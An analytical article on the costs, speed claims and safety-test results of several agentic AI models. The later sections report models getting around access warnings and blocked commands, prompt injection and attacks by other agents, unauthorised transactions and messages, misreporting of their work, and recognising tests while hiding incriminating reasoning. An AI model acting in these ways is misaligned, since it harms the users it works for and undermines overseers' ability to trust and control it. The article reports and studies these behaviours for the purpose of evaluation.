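Anthropic adds no such surcharge to Sonnet 5.5's prices for contexts of up to a million tokens. Aleinikov calculates that a call with 400,000 tokens of context costs almost the same on Terra as on Sonnet, even though Terra's list prices are half of Sonnet's. That is a good reason to check a harness's memory settings before choosing a model by price.

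Waiting can also raise the cost of a task, because providers keep cached input for a limited time. If an agent with 250,000 tokens of earlier work pauses for a manager's approval and the cache expires, Terra has to process those tokens again at the full rate. They would then cost about $0.25 in the next call instead of just over $0.01.

OpenAI charges separately for some tools. In August, its developer price list gave $10 per 1,000 web searches and $0.12 for a 20-minute session in a container with 4 GB of memory. A container is an isolated space on OpenAI's servers where the model can run code. If the job in the example needed 20 searches and 40 minutes of container time, these charges would add $0.44. The total would then be $2.64 on GPT-5.6 Terra and $1.24 on GPT-6.1 Terra, so the new model would cost 47% as much as the old one instead of 36%. A company that rents Windows desktops for its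 agents would also have to add the rent, which doesn't fall when tokens get cheaper.

### Nine times cheaper than Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI's comparison of Terra with Claude Opus 5.5 appears to contain an arithmetic error. OpenAI says Terra costs one fourth as much per token and is over three times as token-efficient. Together, those figures would put Terra's cost at less than one twelfth of Opus 5.5's, but OpenAI reports about one ninth.

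The price ratio seems right, since Terra's $1 and $5 are a quarter of Opus 5.5's $4 and $20. Terra's cached input would also cost a quarter as much if Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same 95% discount as Sonnet 5.5. A smaller discount would make Terra's price advantage larger, so cached prices are unlikely to explain why OpenAI's figure is lower than 12.

The best explanation is that "token efficient" refers mainly to output tokens. A model that reasons three times as long doesn't necessarily take three times as many screenshots or read three times as many files. In the example, Terra's output cost $0.25 and its input cost $0.55, for a total of $0.80. If Opus 5.5 wrote three times as much output at four times the price, its output would cost $3.00. If it used about 1.9 times as much input, also at four times the price, its input would cost about $4.20. The total would be about $7.20, nine times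 Terra's.

Measurements by Artificial Analysis fit this explanation. Le Recul recorded them on 30 October, with all models at max effort. The last two columns here divide each bill, using the list price of output:

| Model | Cost per task | Output tokens per task | Cost of output | Rest of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.96 | 60,000 | $0.30 | $0.66 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $1.27 | 68,000 | $0.68 | $0.59 |
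| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10.02 | 285,000 | $2.85 | $7.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $10.04 | 173,000 | $3.46 | $6.58 |

Opus 5.5 used 2.9 times as many output tokens as Terra, at four times the price per token, so its output cost about 11.5 times as much. Its total cost was 10.5 times Terra's. The remaining cost, presumably almost all for input, was ten times Terra's, so Opus 5.5 probably used about 2.5 times as much input. These estimates are approximate because the averages for cost and tokens may not weight the tests the same way.

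OpenAI's ratio of nine looks reasonable given an independent ratio of 10.5, although the two come from different tasks. However, both comparisons use max effort, and Anthropic's newest models use unusually many tokens at that setting. Sonnet 5.5 produced more output per task than any other model Artificial Analysis had measured.

The cost gap between Terra and Sonnet is much smaller at medium effort. Le Recul found that on OpenAI's charts, Terra matched or beat Sonnet 5.5 at medium and cost between a third and nearly a half less. That makes Sonnet less than twice as expensive as Terra, compared with ten times as expensive in Artificial Analysis' tests at max effort. The tests differ, but the effort setting probably explains most of the change.

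The same may be true of Opus. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra* compares the previous versions of both models on an older index. At low effort, Opus 5 cost $0.43 per task, about four times as much as GPT-5.6 Terra at $0.10. A customer who runs Opus 5.5 at a moderate setting may therefore not cut the bill to a ninth by moving to Terra.

### Terra, Sol and Astra

Since each of Terra's three token prices is half of Sol's, any difference between 50% and the actual saving must come from the tokens. On OpenAI's own tests at max effort, Le Recul reports savings from 8% to 50%:

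| Test | Terra's cost per task | Sol's cost per task | Saving | Terra's token use, weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | $1.01 | $2.00 | 50% | About the same as Sol's |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | $4.15 | $5.47 | 24% | About 1.5 times Sol's |
| MMMU-Pro | $0.012 | $0.013 | 8% | Nearly twice Sol's |

On Agents' Last Exam, Terra and Sol have to read many of the same files and screens, so a difference in how long they reason may have little effect on the bill. On MMMU-Pro, each question has little input and the model can use most of its tokens for reasoning. Terra seems to need more reasoning than Sol to reach a similar score there. If a company asked one question like those on MMMU-Pro about each of a million product photos, choosing Terra over Sol at max effort would save only about $1,000 on a bill of $13,000.

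Independent results also show a saving of less than half. When Terra came out, Aleinikov reported Artificial Analysis' figures of $0.40 per task for Terra and $0.72 for Sol, a saving of 44%. Terra wrote 130 million output tokens over the whole set of tests, nearly twice Sol's 67 million, so its output cost almost as much at list prices ($650, compared with $670 for Sol). Nearly all the saving therefore came from input.

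By 30 October, the cost per task measured by Artificial Analysis had risen to $0.96 for Terra and $1.27 for Sol, and the saving from using Terra had fallen to 24%. Artificial Analysis had introduced version 5 of its index in between, while the models themselves hadn't become more expensive. The index scores that Le Recul lists beside the costs are from that version. Terra now wrote slightly fewer output tokens per task than Sol, but the cost breakdown suggests that it used more than twice as much input. It may have taken more steps, read more material or made less use of the cache. Fewer output tokens therefore don't guarantee a proportionally lower cost.

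Terra's cost advantage over Astra is much larger. With the same tokens as in the worked example, Astra would cost $10.50, about 13 times as much as Terra. That is more than the factor of ten in OpenAI's claim because Astra's cached input costs 20 times as much. Artificial Analysis measured a smaller gap on the index in use when Terra came out, where Astra cost $3.26 per task, about eight times Terra's $0.40. Terra must have used more tokens than Astra, since each of its prices is at most a tenth of Astra's. This comparison covers mostly text tasks, so the gap may be different for computer use.

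Astra used fewer tokens than the older GPT-5.6 Sol but cost more per task. OODA Loop reports that all of Astra's token prices were 2.5 times Sol's. On the same index, Sol cost $1.99 per task and Astra cost 64% more, which implies that Astra used roughly a third fewer tokens, weighted by price.

### What "three times faster" requires

OpenAI claims that Terra completes tasks more than three times faster than GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The claim appears in the part of the launch post about Agents' Last Exam, so it is probably about that test. It directly follows the comparison with Opus 5.5 at max effort, so it may refer to max effort too. If Terra ran at medium effort and the others at max, some of the speedup would come from Terra's lower effort setting.

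The time an agent takes has three main parts:

time = time writing tokens + (number of calls × delay per call) + time waiting for software

A model's output speed affects only the first part. Artificial Analysis measured 104 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Terra at max effort. At that speed, the 50,000 output tokens in the worked example would take about eight minutes. If the system took three seconds on each of the 100 calls to send the screenshot and have the model process it, that would add five minutes. Loading web pages, saving files and running simulations would take more time.

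Waiting for software limits how much a faster model can help. Imagine a 40-minute task with 30 minutes of model time, including the delays, and 10 minutes of software time. Finishing it three times faster means taking 13.3 minutes. If the software still needs its 10 minutes, only 3.3 are left for the model, which has to be nine times faster:

| Change | Model time | Software time | Total | Overall gain |
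|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | — |
| Model three times faster | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 times |
| Model nine times faster | 3.3 minutes | 10 minutes | 13.3 minutes | 3 times |
| Model three times faster and half as many steps | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 times |

The last row assumes that half the steps means half the waiting. This is reasonable if the agent waits for a page to load after each click, but not if it waits for a single long simulation. Taking fewer steps reduces all three parts of the time. An agent that exports a table with one command instead of copying 200 rows on the screen will finish much sooner, even if the model writes no faster.

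A threefold speedup across varied professional tasks is therefore large if OpenAI timed the whole task, including the time the software took, but much easier to achieve if it counted only the model's time.

OpenAI also offers a Fast mode for Astra that runs at up to twice the standard speed for twice the price. If Terra were three times as fast as Astra in standard mode, and model time made up the whole task, Fast mode could reduce the gap to about 1.5 times. Astra would then cost about 16 times as much as Terra, going by Artificial Analysis' figures, which is a lot to pay to save a few minutes on most office work.

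### OpenAI's simulated clock

For the launch of Astra, OpenAI reported speed results in September from "latency simulations" on OSWorld 2.0. Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, about 47% less than GPT-5.6 Sol's roughly 75 minutes, and scored higher.

OpenAI doesn't explain how the simulation works. Typically, such a method records what the agent did in a test, then calculates how long the same actions would take at assumed speeds. For example, an agent might make 200 calls and produce 60,000 output tokens. At two seconds of delay per call and 50 tokens per second, the model time would be about 27 minutes. At 100 tokens per second, it would be about 17 minutes for the same actions.

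Simulating task times with fixed model speeds makes the comparison fairer. During a large test, a model may run slowly because many copies share the same hardware, or quickly because no customers are using it, and fixed speeds remove these differences. But the result depends on the assumed speeds, and a customer at a busy time of day may wait much longer. A simulation can also leave out software time or include it at a standard value.

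For the demonstration videos in the same post, OpenAI instead gives the actual time from start to finish. Those times are closer to a user's experience, but each comes from a single run that OpenAI chose to show.

If OpenAI also timed Terra by simulation, the threefold speedup would be calculated rather than measured from actual waiting times. A model three times faster than Astra would need about 13 minutes for an average OSWorld 2.0 task.

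The harness can add a separate gain, as it did on Mind2Web, where OpenAI credited a 1.9-fold speed-up to Astra and the updated Codex together. The simulated times on OSWorld also differ by a factor of about 1.9. Multiplying the two to get a 3.6-fold speed-up would count Astra's efficiency twice, because the Mind2Web figure already includes it. Similarly, a user who moves from GPT-5.6 Terra in an old version of Codex to GPT-6.1 Terra in the current one may see a speed-up that comes partly from Codex.

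Independent timings put Terra ahead, but by much less than OpenAI's claim. Le Recul lists these average times from Artificial Analysis, again at max effort:

| Model | Average time per task | Compared with Terra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 655 seconds | — |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 861 seconds | 1.3 times as long |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,152 seconds | 1.8 times as long |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,301 seconds | 2.0 times as long |

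Terra also finished fastest when Plotly, which makes data-analysis tools, tested Terra, Sol and Sonnet 5.5 on 43 private questions about wind-turbine data. The evidence that Terra is fast is therefore fairly good. Its threefold advantage over Sol on Agents' Last Exam may be real, but the work there is different, and the advantage may not carry over to other jobs. A job that takes Sol 30 minutes would take Terra about 23 minutes at Artificial Analysis' ratio, compared with less than 10 at the ratio from Agents' Last Exam.

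### What extra time and money buy

Paying more or waiting longer often doesn't produce better work. In June, Sun and colleagues found that an agent's cost and running time didn't reliably predict its score on Agents' Last Exam. One agent may spend an hour repeating a method that can't work, while another finishes the job in five minutes with a short script. A run may also cost little only because the agent stopped early and left out half the files.

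More recent results also show that a higher cost per task doesn't always bring a higher score. On version 5 of Artificial Analysis' index, Sonnet 5.5 cost about eight times as much per task as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored one point lower. On OpenAI's charts for Agents' Last Exam, Terra cost half as much as Sol and scored 1.4 points higher, but that lead is too small to mean much. Le Recul quotes a Hacker News commenter who says he works at OpenAI and that the margin of error on these charts is usually around 5% either way.

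A model's most expensive setting isn't always its best. In Artificial Analysis's coding tests, GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points higher at xhigh effort than at max. At xhigh, it also scored one point higher than Astra, for less than 15% of the cost. On Agents' Last Exam, Terra gained only about four points between low and max effort, which supports OpenAI's advice to start at medium.

The cost per attempt also doesn't account for failures. Terra fully passed 41.8% of the tasks on version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, so at $1.01 per attempt, each passed task would cost about $2.40 in tokens. Opus 5.5 fully passed 43.4%. If each of its attempts cost nine times as much as Terra's, or about $9.10, each passed task would cost about $21. These figures are rough because the costs come from version 1 and the pass rates from version 1.1.

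Somebody also has to check which jobs the agent finished. If a person who costs $30 an hour spent ten minutes checking each attempt, that would add $5 per attempt. The total per finished job would be about $14 with Terra and $32 with Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 would then cost a little over twice as much as Terra, instead of nine times as much, and most of the money spent on Terra's jobs would pay for checking.

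## Whether the model stays within its instructions while using a computer

An agent can complete a task correctly and still take unauthorized actions along the way. The graders of Agents' Last Exam can easily miss these actions because they mostly inspect the files an agent leaves behind.

Suppose a company asks an agent to enter an invoice from Harlow Paper Ltd into its accounting software. The agent copies the invoice details correctly. It also notices that the bank account on the invoice differs from the one in the supplier's record, and it updates the record without being asked. A program that compares only the new entry with a reference copy gives full credit. If the invoice is a forgery, the company's future payments to Harlow will go to a thief until somebody notices.

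A grader can catch the change only if the task's author thought to check for it. OSWorld's graders examine the final state of the machine, so they could compare the supplier's record before and after. But they may need a log of the agent's actions to tell whether it opened the payroll files while looking for an address, or sent the invoice to an outsider.

Grading by results also favours persistence. An agent that stops at a locked folder and reports the problem may score 0 because it has nothing to submit, while one that gets the same data in a way the owner didn't intend can score 1. Many employers would prefer the agent that stopped. OpenAI therefore needs separate tests to find out whether a model respects limits.

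### Blocked commands and warnings

OpenAI published its tests of whether GPT-6.1 Terra stays within its instructions while using a computer in the model's system card of 26 October. Lee (2026) reports the main rates from that card in *GPT-6.1 테라*. The card is an addendum to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where the company explains how it designed the tests.

One test concerns Auto-review, a safeguard in Codex that uses a second model to check certain commands that would run outside the agent's isolated workspace. When Auto-review blocks a command, the agent receives an instruction not to try anything substantially similar. Each run starts partway through an office task, just after a command has been blocked. The agent passes if it stops or looks for a safer way to do the task, and fails if it retries a similar command or tries to evade the check. Terra and GPT-6 Astra made no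 attempt to get around Auto-review, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs at max effort.

In the other test, Respecting Warnings, the barrier comes from the software the agent is using, such as a message denying access to a file. The agent fails if it sees the barrier and looks for another way to do what the barrier was meant to prevent. Terra failed in 29.6% of simulated runs at max effort. This is the more alarming figure in the press, where Wheatley reported that Terra went against restrictions in nearly 30% of runs.

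| Test | GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting Auto-review | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Respecting Warnings | 29.6% | 19% | 64% |

Lower is better in both rows. OpenAI ran both tests without the safeguards it uses in its products. The figures for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol come from the original September card, and OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests later that month. The gap between Terra and Astra may partly reflect a change in the test.

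Every run of Respecting Warnings begins at a barrier, so the 29.6% is a share of those encounters, not of all the jobs an agent does. If a company's agent met a barrier in 2% of its jobs and behaved as Terra did in the test, it would get around a restriction in about 6 jobs out of 1,000. The actual rate could be higher or lower, because OpenAI chose the situations to be difficult. OpenAI also describes most of the situations as low-stakes and thinks many of its production safeguards would plausibly stop the agent.

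Terra's two results may differ because an Auto-review refusal includes an explicit instruction not to try similar actions, and an access error doesn't. After an access error, the agent has to infer that the owner wants it to stay out, rather than that something is broken. Terra may be better at following a stated prohibition than at recognising an unstated one. If so, a company would do well to write "do not change supplier records" in the agent's instructions, even if it seems too obvious to mention.

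Wheatley suggests that Terra's greater abilities made it slightly less safe, and Lee concludes that a cheaper, faster model showed a stronger drive to finish the job. The comparison with Astra fits that view, but the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol does not. Sol was slower and more expensive than Terra and scored lower on Agents' Last Exam, yet it continued past warnings more than twice as often. Running GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6.1 Terra on the same version of Respecting Warnings would test the idea better.

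### Malicious instructions in the material

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or an invoice. For example, a forged invoice might include a line telling the agent to approve payment immediately. A person would probably find the line suspicious, but a model receives the user's request and the invoice as parts of the same input, so it has to work out whose instructions to follow.

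OpenAI tests resistance to hidden attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for the previous generation. At a failure rate of 0.21%, about two of every 1,000 malicious invoices would succeed, and an attacker can try many times.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, used 1,810 attacks to measure the effect of repeated attempts on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had safeguards enabled in this test. OpenAI doesn't specify which safeguards, if any, were active in its own test.

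Those rates are for Astra, and Terra may not be as resistant. Lee reports that in a related test, Terra took unauthorised actions in 11 of 80 runs (13.75%) after reading messages from other agents. Wheatley describes this figure as a share of "use cases", but the runs were simulations rather than customers' jobs.

The test is almost certainly the one OpenAI describes in Astra's card. The agent has a browsing task but no internet connection, and can reach only a simulated message board, where messages encourage it to reveal private information, promise favours or approve access it shouldn't. OpenAI counts engaging with the board (reading and replying) separately from following the improper instructions. In September, Astra engaged in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions, while GPT-5.6 Sol engaged in 84% and followed them in 52%.

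GPT-6.1 Sol's rate on the test was 1.25%, which is one run if OpenAI also ran that model 80 times. Two equally reliable models would produce a split as uneven as 11 to 1 in only about one of 200 comparisons, so Terra probably is weaker than Sol here. The size of the gap is less certain, because with only 80 runs, Terra's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 23%.

OpenAI designed and repeatedly revised this test to provoke misbehaviour, and ran it without production safeguards. An invoice agent may never encounter a message board full of bad advice, so 13.75% isn't an estimate of how often Terra would misbehave in an accounts department. But the agent will read documents from strangers every day, and a few of those strangers may be dishonest. For such work, the difference between Terra and Sol on this test seems to matter more than their four-point difference on a general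 index of ability.

### Honest reports of the work

A user who doesn't watch the agent work relies on its final message to learn what it did. If the agent reports that it changed Harlow's bank details, an employee can call the supplier and undo the change before the next payment, but nobody has a reason to check if the agent reports only that the invoice is in the system.

This kind of honesty differs from the factual accuracy that OpenAI measures with questions on which earlier models made mistakes. A model can get facts wrong but report truthfully what it did, or complete most of a job correctly and falsely claim to have checked the result. Claude Opus 4.7 came close to the latter with its estimated figures in the injection-moulding task.

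OpenAI uses two main tests of honesty. In one, the model does coding tasks that OpenAI selected because they are likely to lead models to misreport their work, for example by claiming to have run a check or to still be working in the background. In the other, the model gets a question that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is broken, and the model fails if its answer doesn't mention this. At max effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its coding work four times as often as Astra, and it failed to mention the broken search tool ten times as often. OpenAI ran the tests without the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products.

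Neither ratio includes Terra, and its weaker result on the message board is a reason not to assume it is as honest as Astra. Newer models aren't always more honest, either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

### Confirmation before consequential actions

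Another of OpenAI's tests is closer to the Harlow example. The agent works in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management software, where the instructions are ambiguous, the permissions are complicated and some records look alike. There is always a safe way to finish the job. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to stop and ask the user, such as before a purchase. These were the results for GPT-5.6 Terra:

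| Unwanted outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Disclosure of data | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Destructive action | 2.4% | 0.0% |

The rate for transactions is higher than the overall rate, presumably because it covers only the tasks where a transaction was possible.

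The policy prevented most of the old Terra's unauthorised transactions but a smaller share of its unauthorised messages. It had much less effect on Astra, whose overall rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. The new Terra could resemble either model, so these rates don't predict its behaviour. They do show that written rules can greatly reduce a model's unwanted actions without changing the model.

According to OpenAI, users of Codex and ChatGPT Work normally have both the confirmation policy and Auto-review. An invoice agent that a developer builds through the API may not have the same protection. The rules also need to fit the job. A policy that requires approval for purchases might not stop an agent from editing a supplier's bank details, since the edit itself moves no money.

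### A simulation of everyday coding

OpenAI also estimates how often a model would misbehave on tasks that weren't chosen to provoke misbehavior. It simulates the model's use on OpenAI employees' Codex tasks, then judges from the model's written reasoning whether the model overstepped. Lee reports that 22 of 48,690 cases for Terra, or 0.045%, were flagged at severity 3 or above. This rate was lower than the previous model's.

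The rate in Respecting Warnings is about 650 times as high. Most of that difference probably comes from the choice of situations, although the two tests also count different things. A low-stakes workaround for an access error would count as a failure in Respecting Warnings but might not be serious enough for a severity-3 flag.

The lower figure is a better guide to everyday coding at OpenAI, but not necessarily to office work elsewhere, because OpenAI's staff know how to instruct an agent and their tasks contain few forged invoices. Even a rate of 0.045% would produce about 450 serious flags in a million jobs. A reviewer who relies on the model's reasoning can also miss violations that the model doesn't mention there. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

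### Signs that the model recognised a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Lee reports signs of such recognition in 9.88% of cases for Terra, compared with 4.35% for GPT-6.1 Sol. In Astra's card, OpenAI looks for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, which is a related sign. That method can't detect recognition that the model doesn't write down.

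How much test recognition affects Terra's results depends on how often the model recognises a test without saying so. Suppose Terra recognised the test in 9.88% of the Respecting Warnings runs and behaved perfectly in all of them. Its failure rate in the other runs would then be 32.8% instead of 29.6%. If it silently recognised the test in half the runs and behaved perfectly in those, its failure rate in the rest would be 59%. Recognition could also raise the failure rate, if the model took a barrier for part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve.

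The perfect score on Auto-review is harder to interpret, because a model could get it by always respecting refusals or by respecting them only when it suspects a test. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, and argues that a new model with the same safety scores as an older one may be less safe. He also thinks it safe to assume that, without a change of course, future Astra models will always recognise a test. Terra's 9.88% is far too low to show that Terra already does, but it doesn't rule this out, because it counts only visible signs that the model recognised a test.
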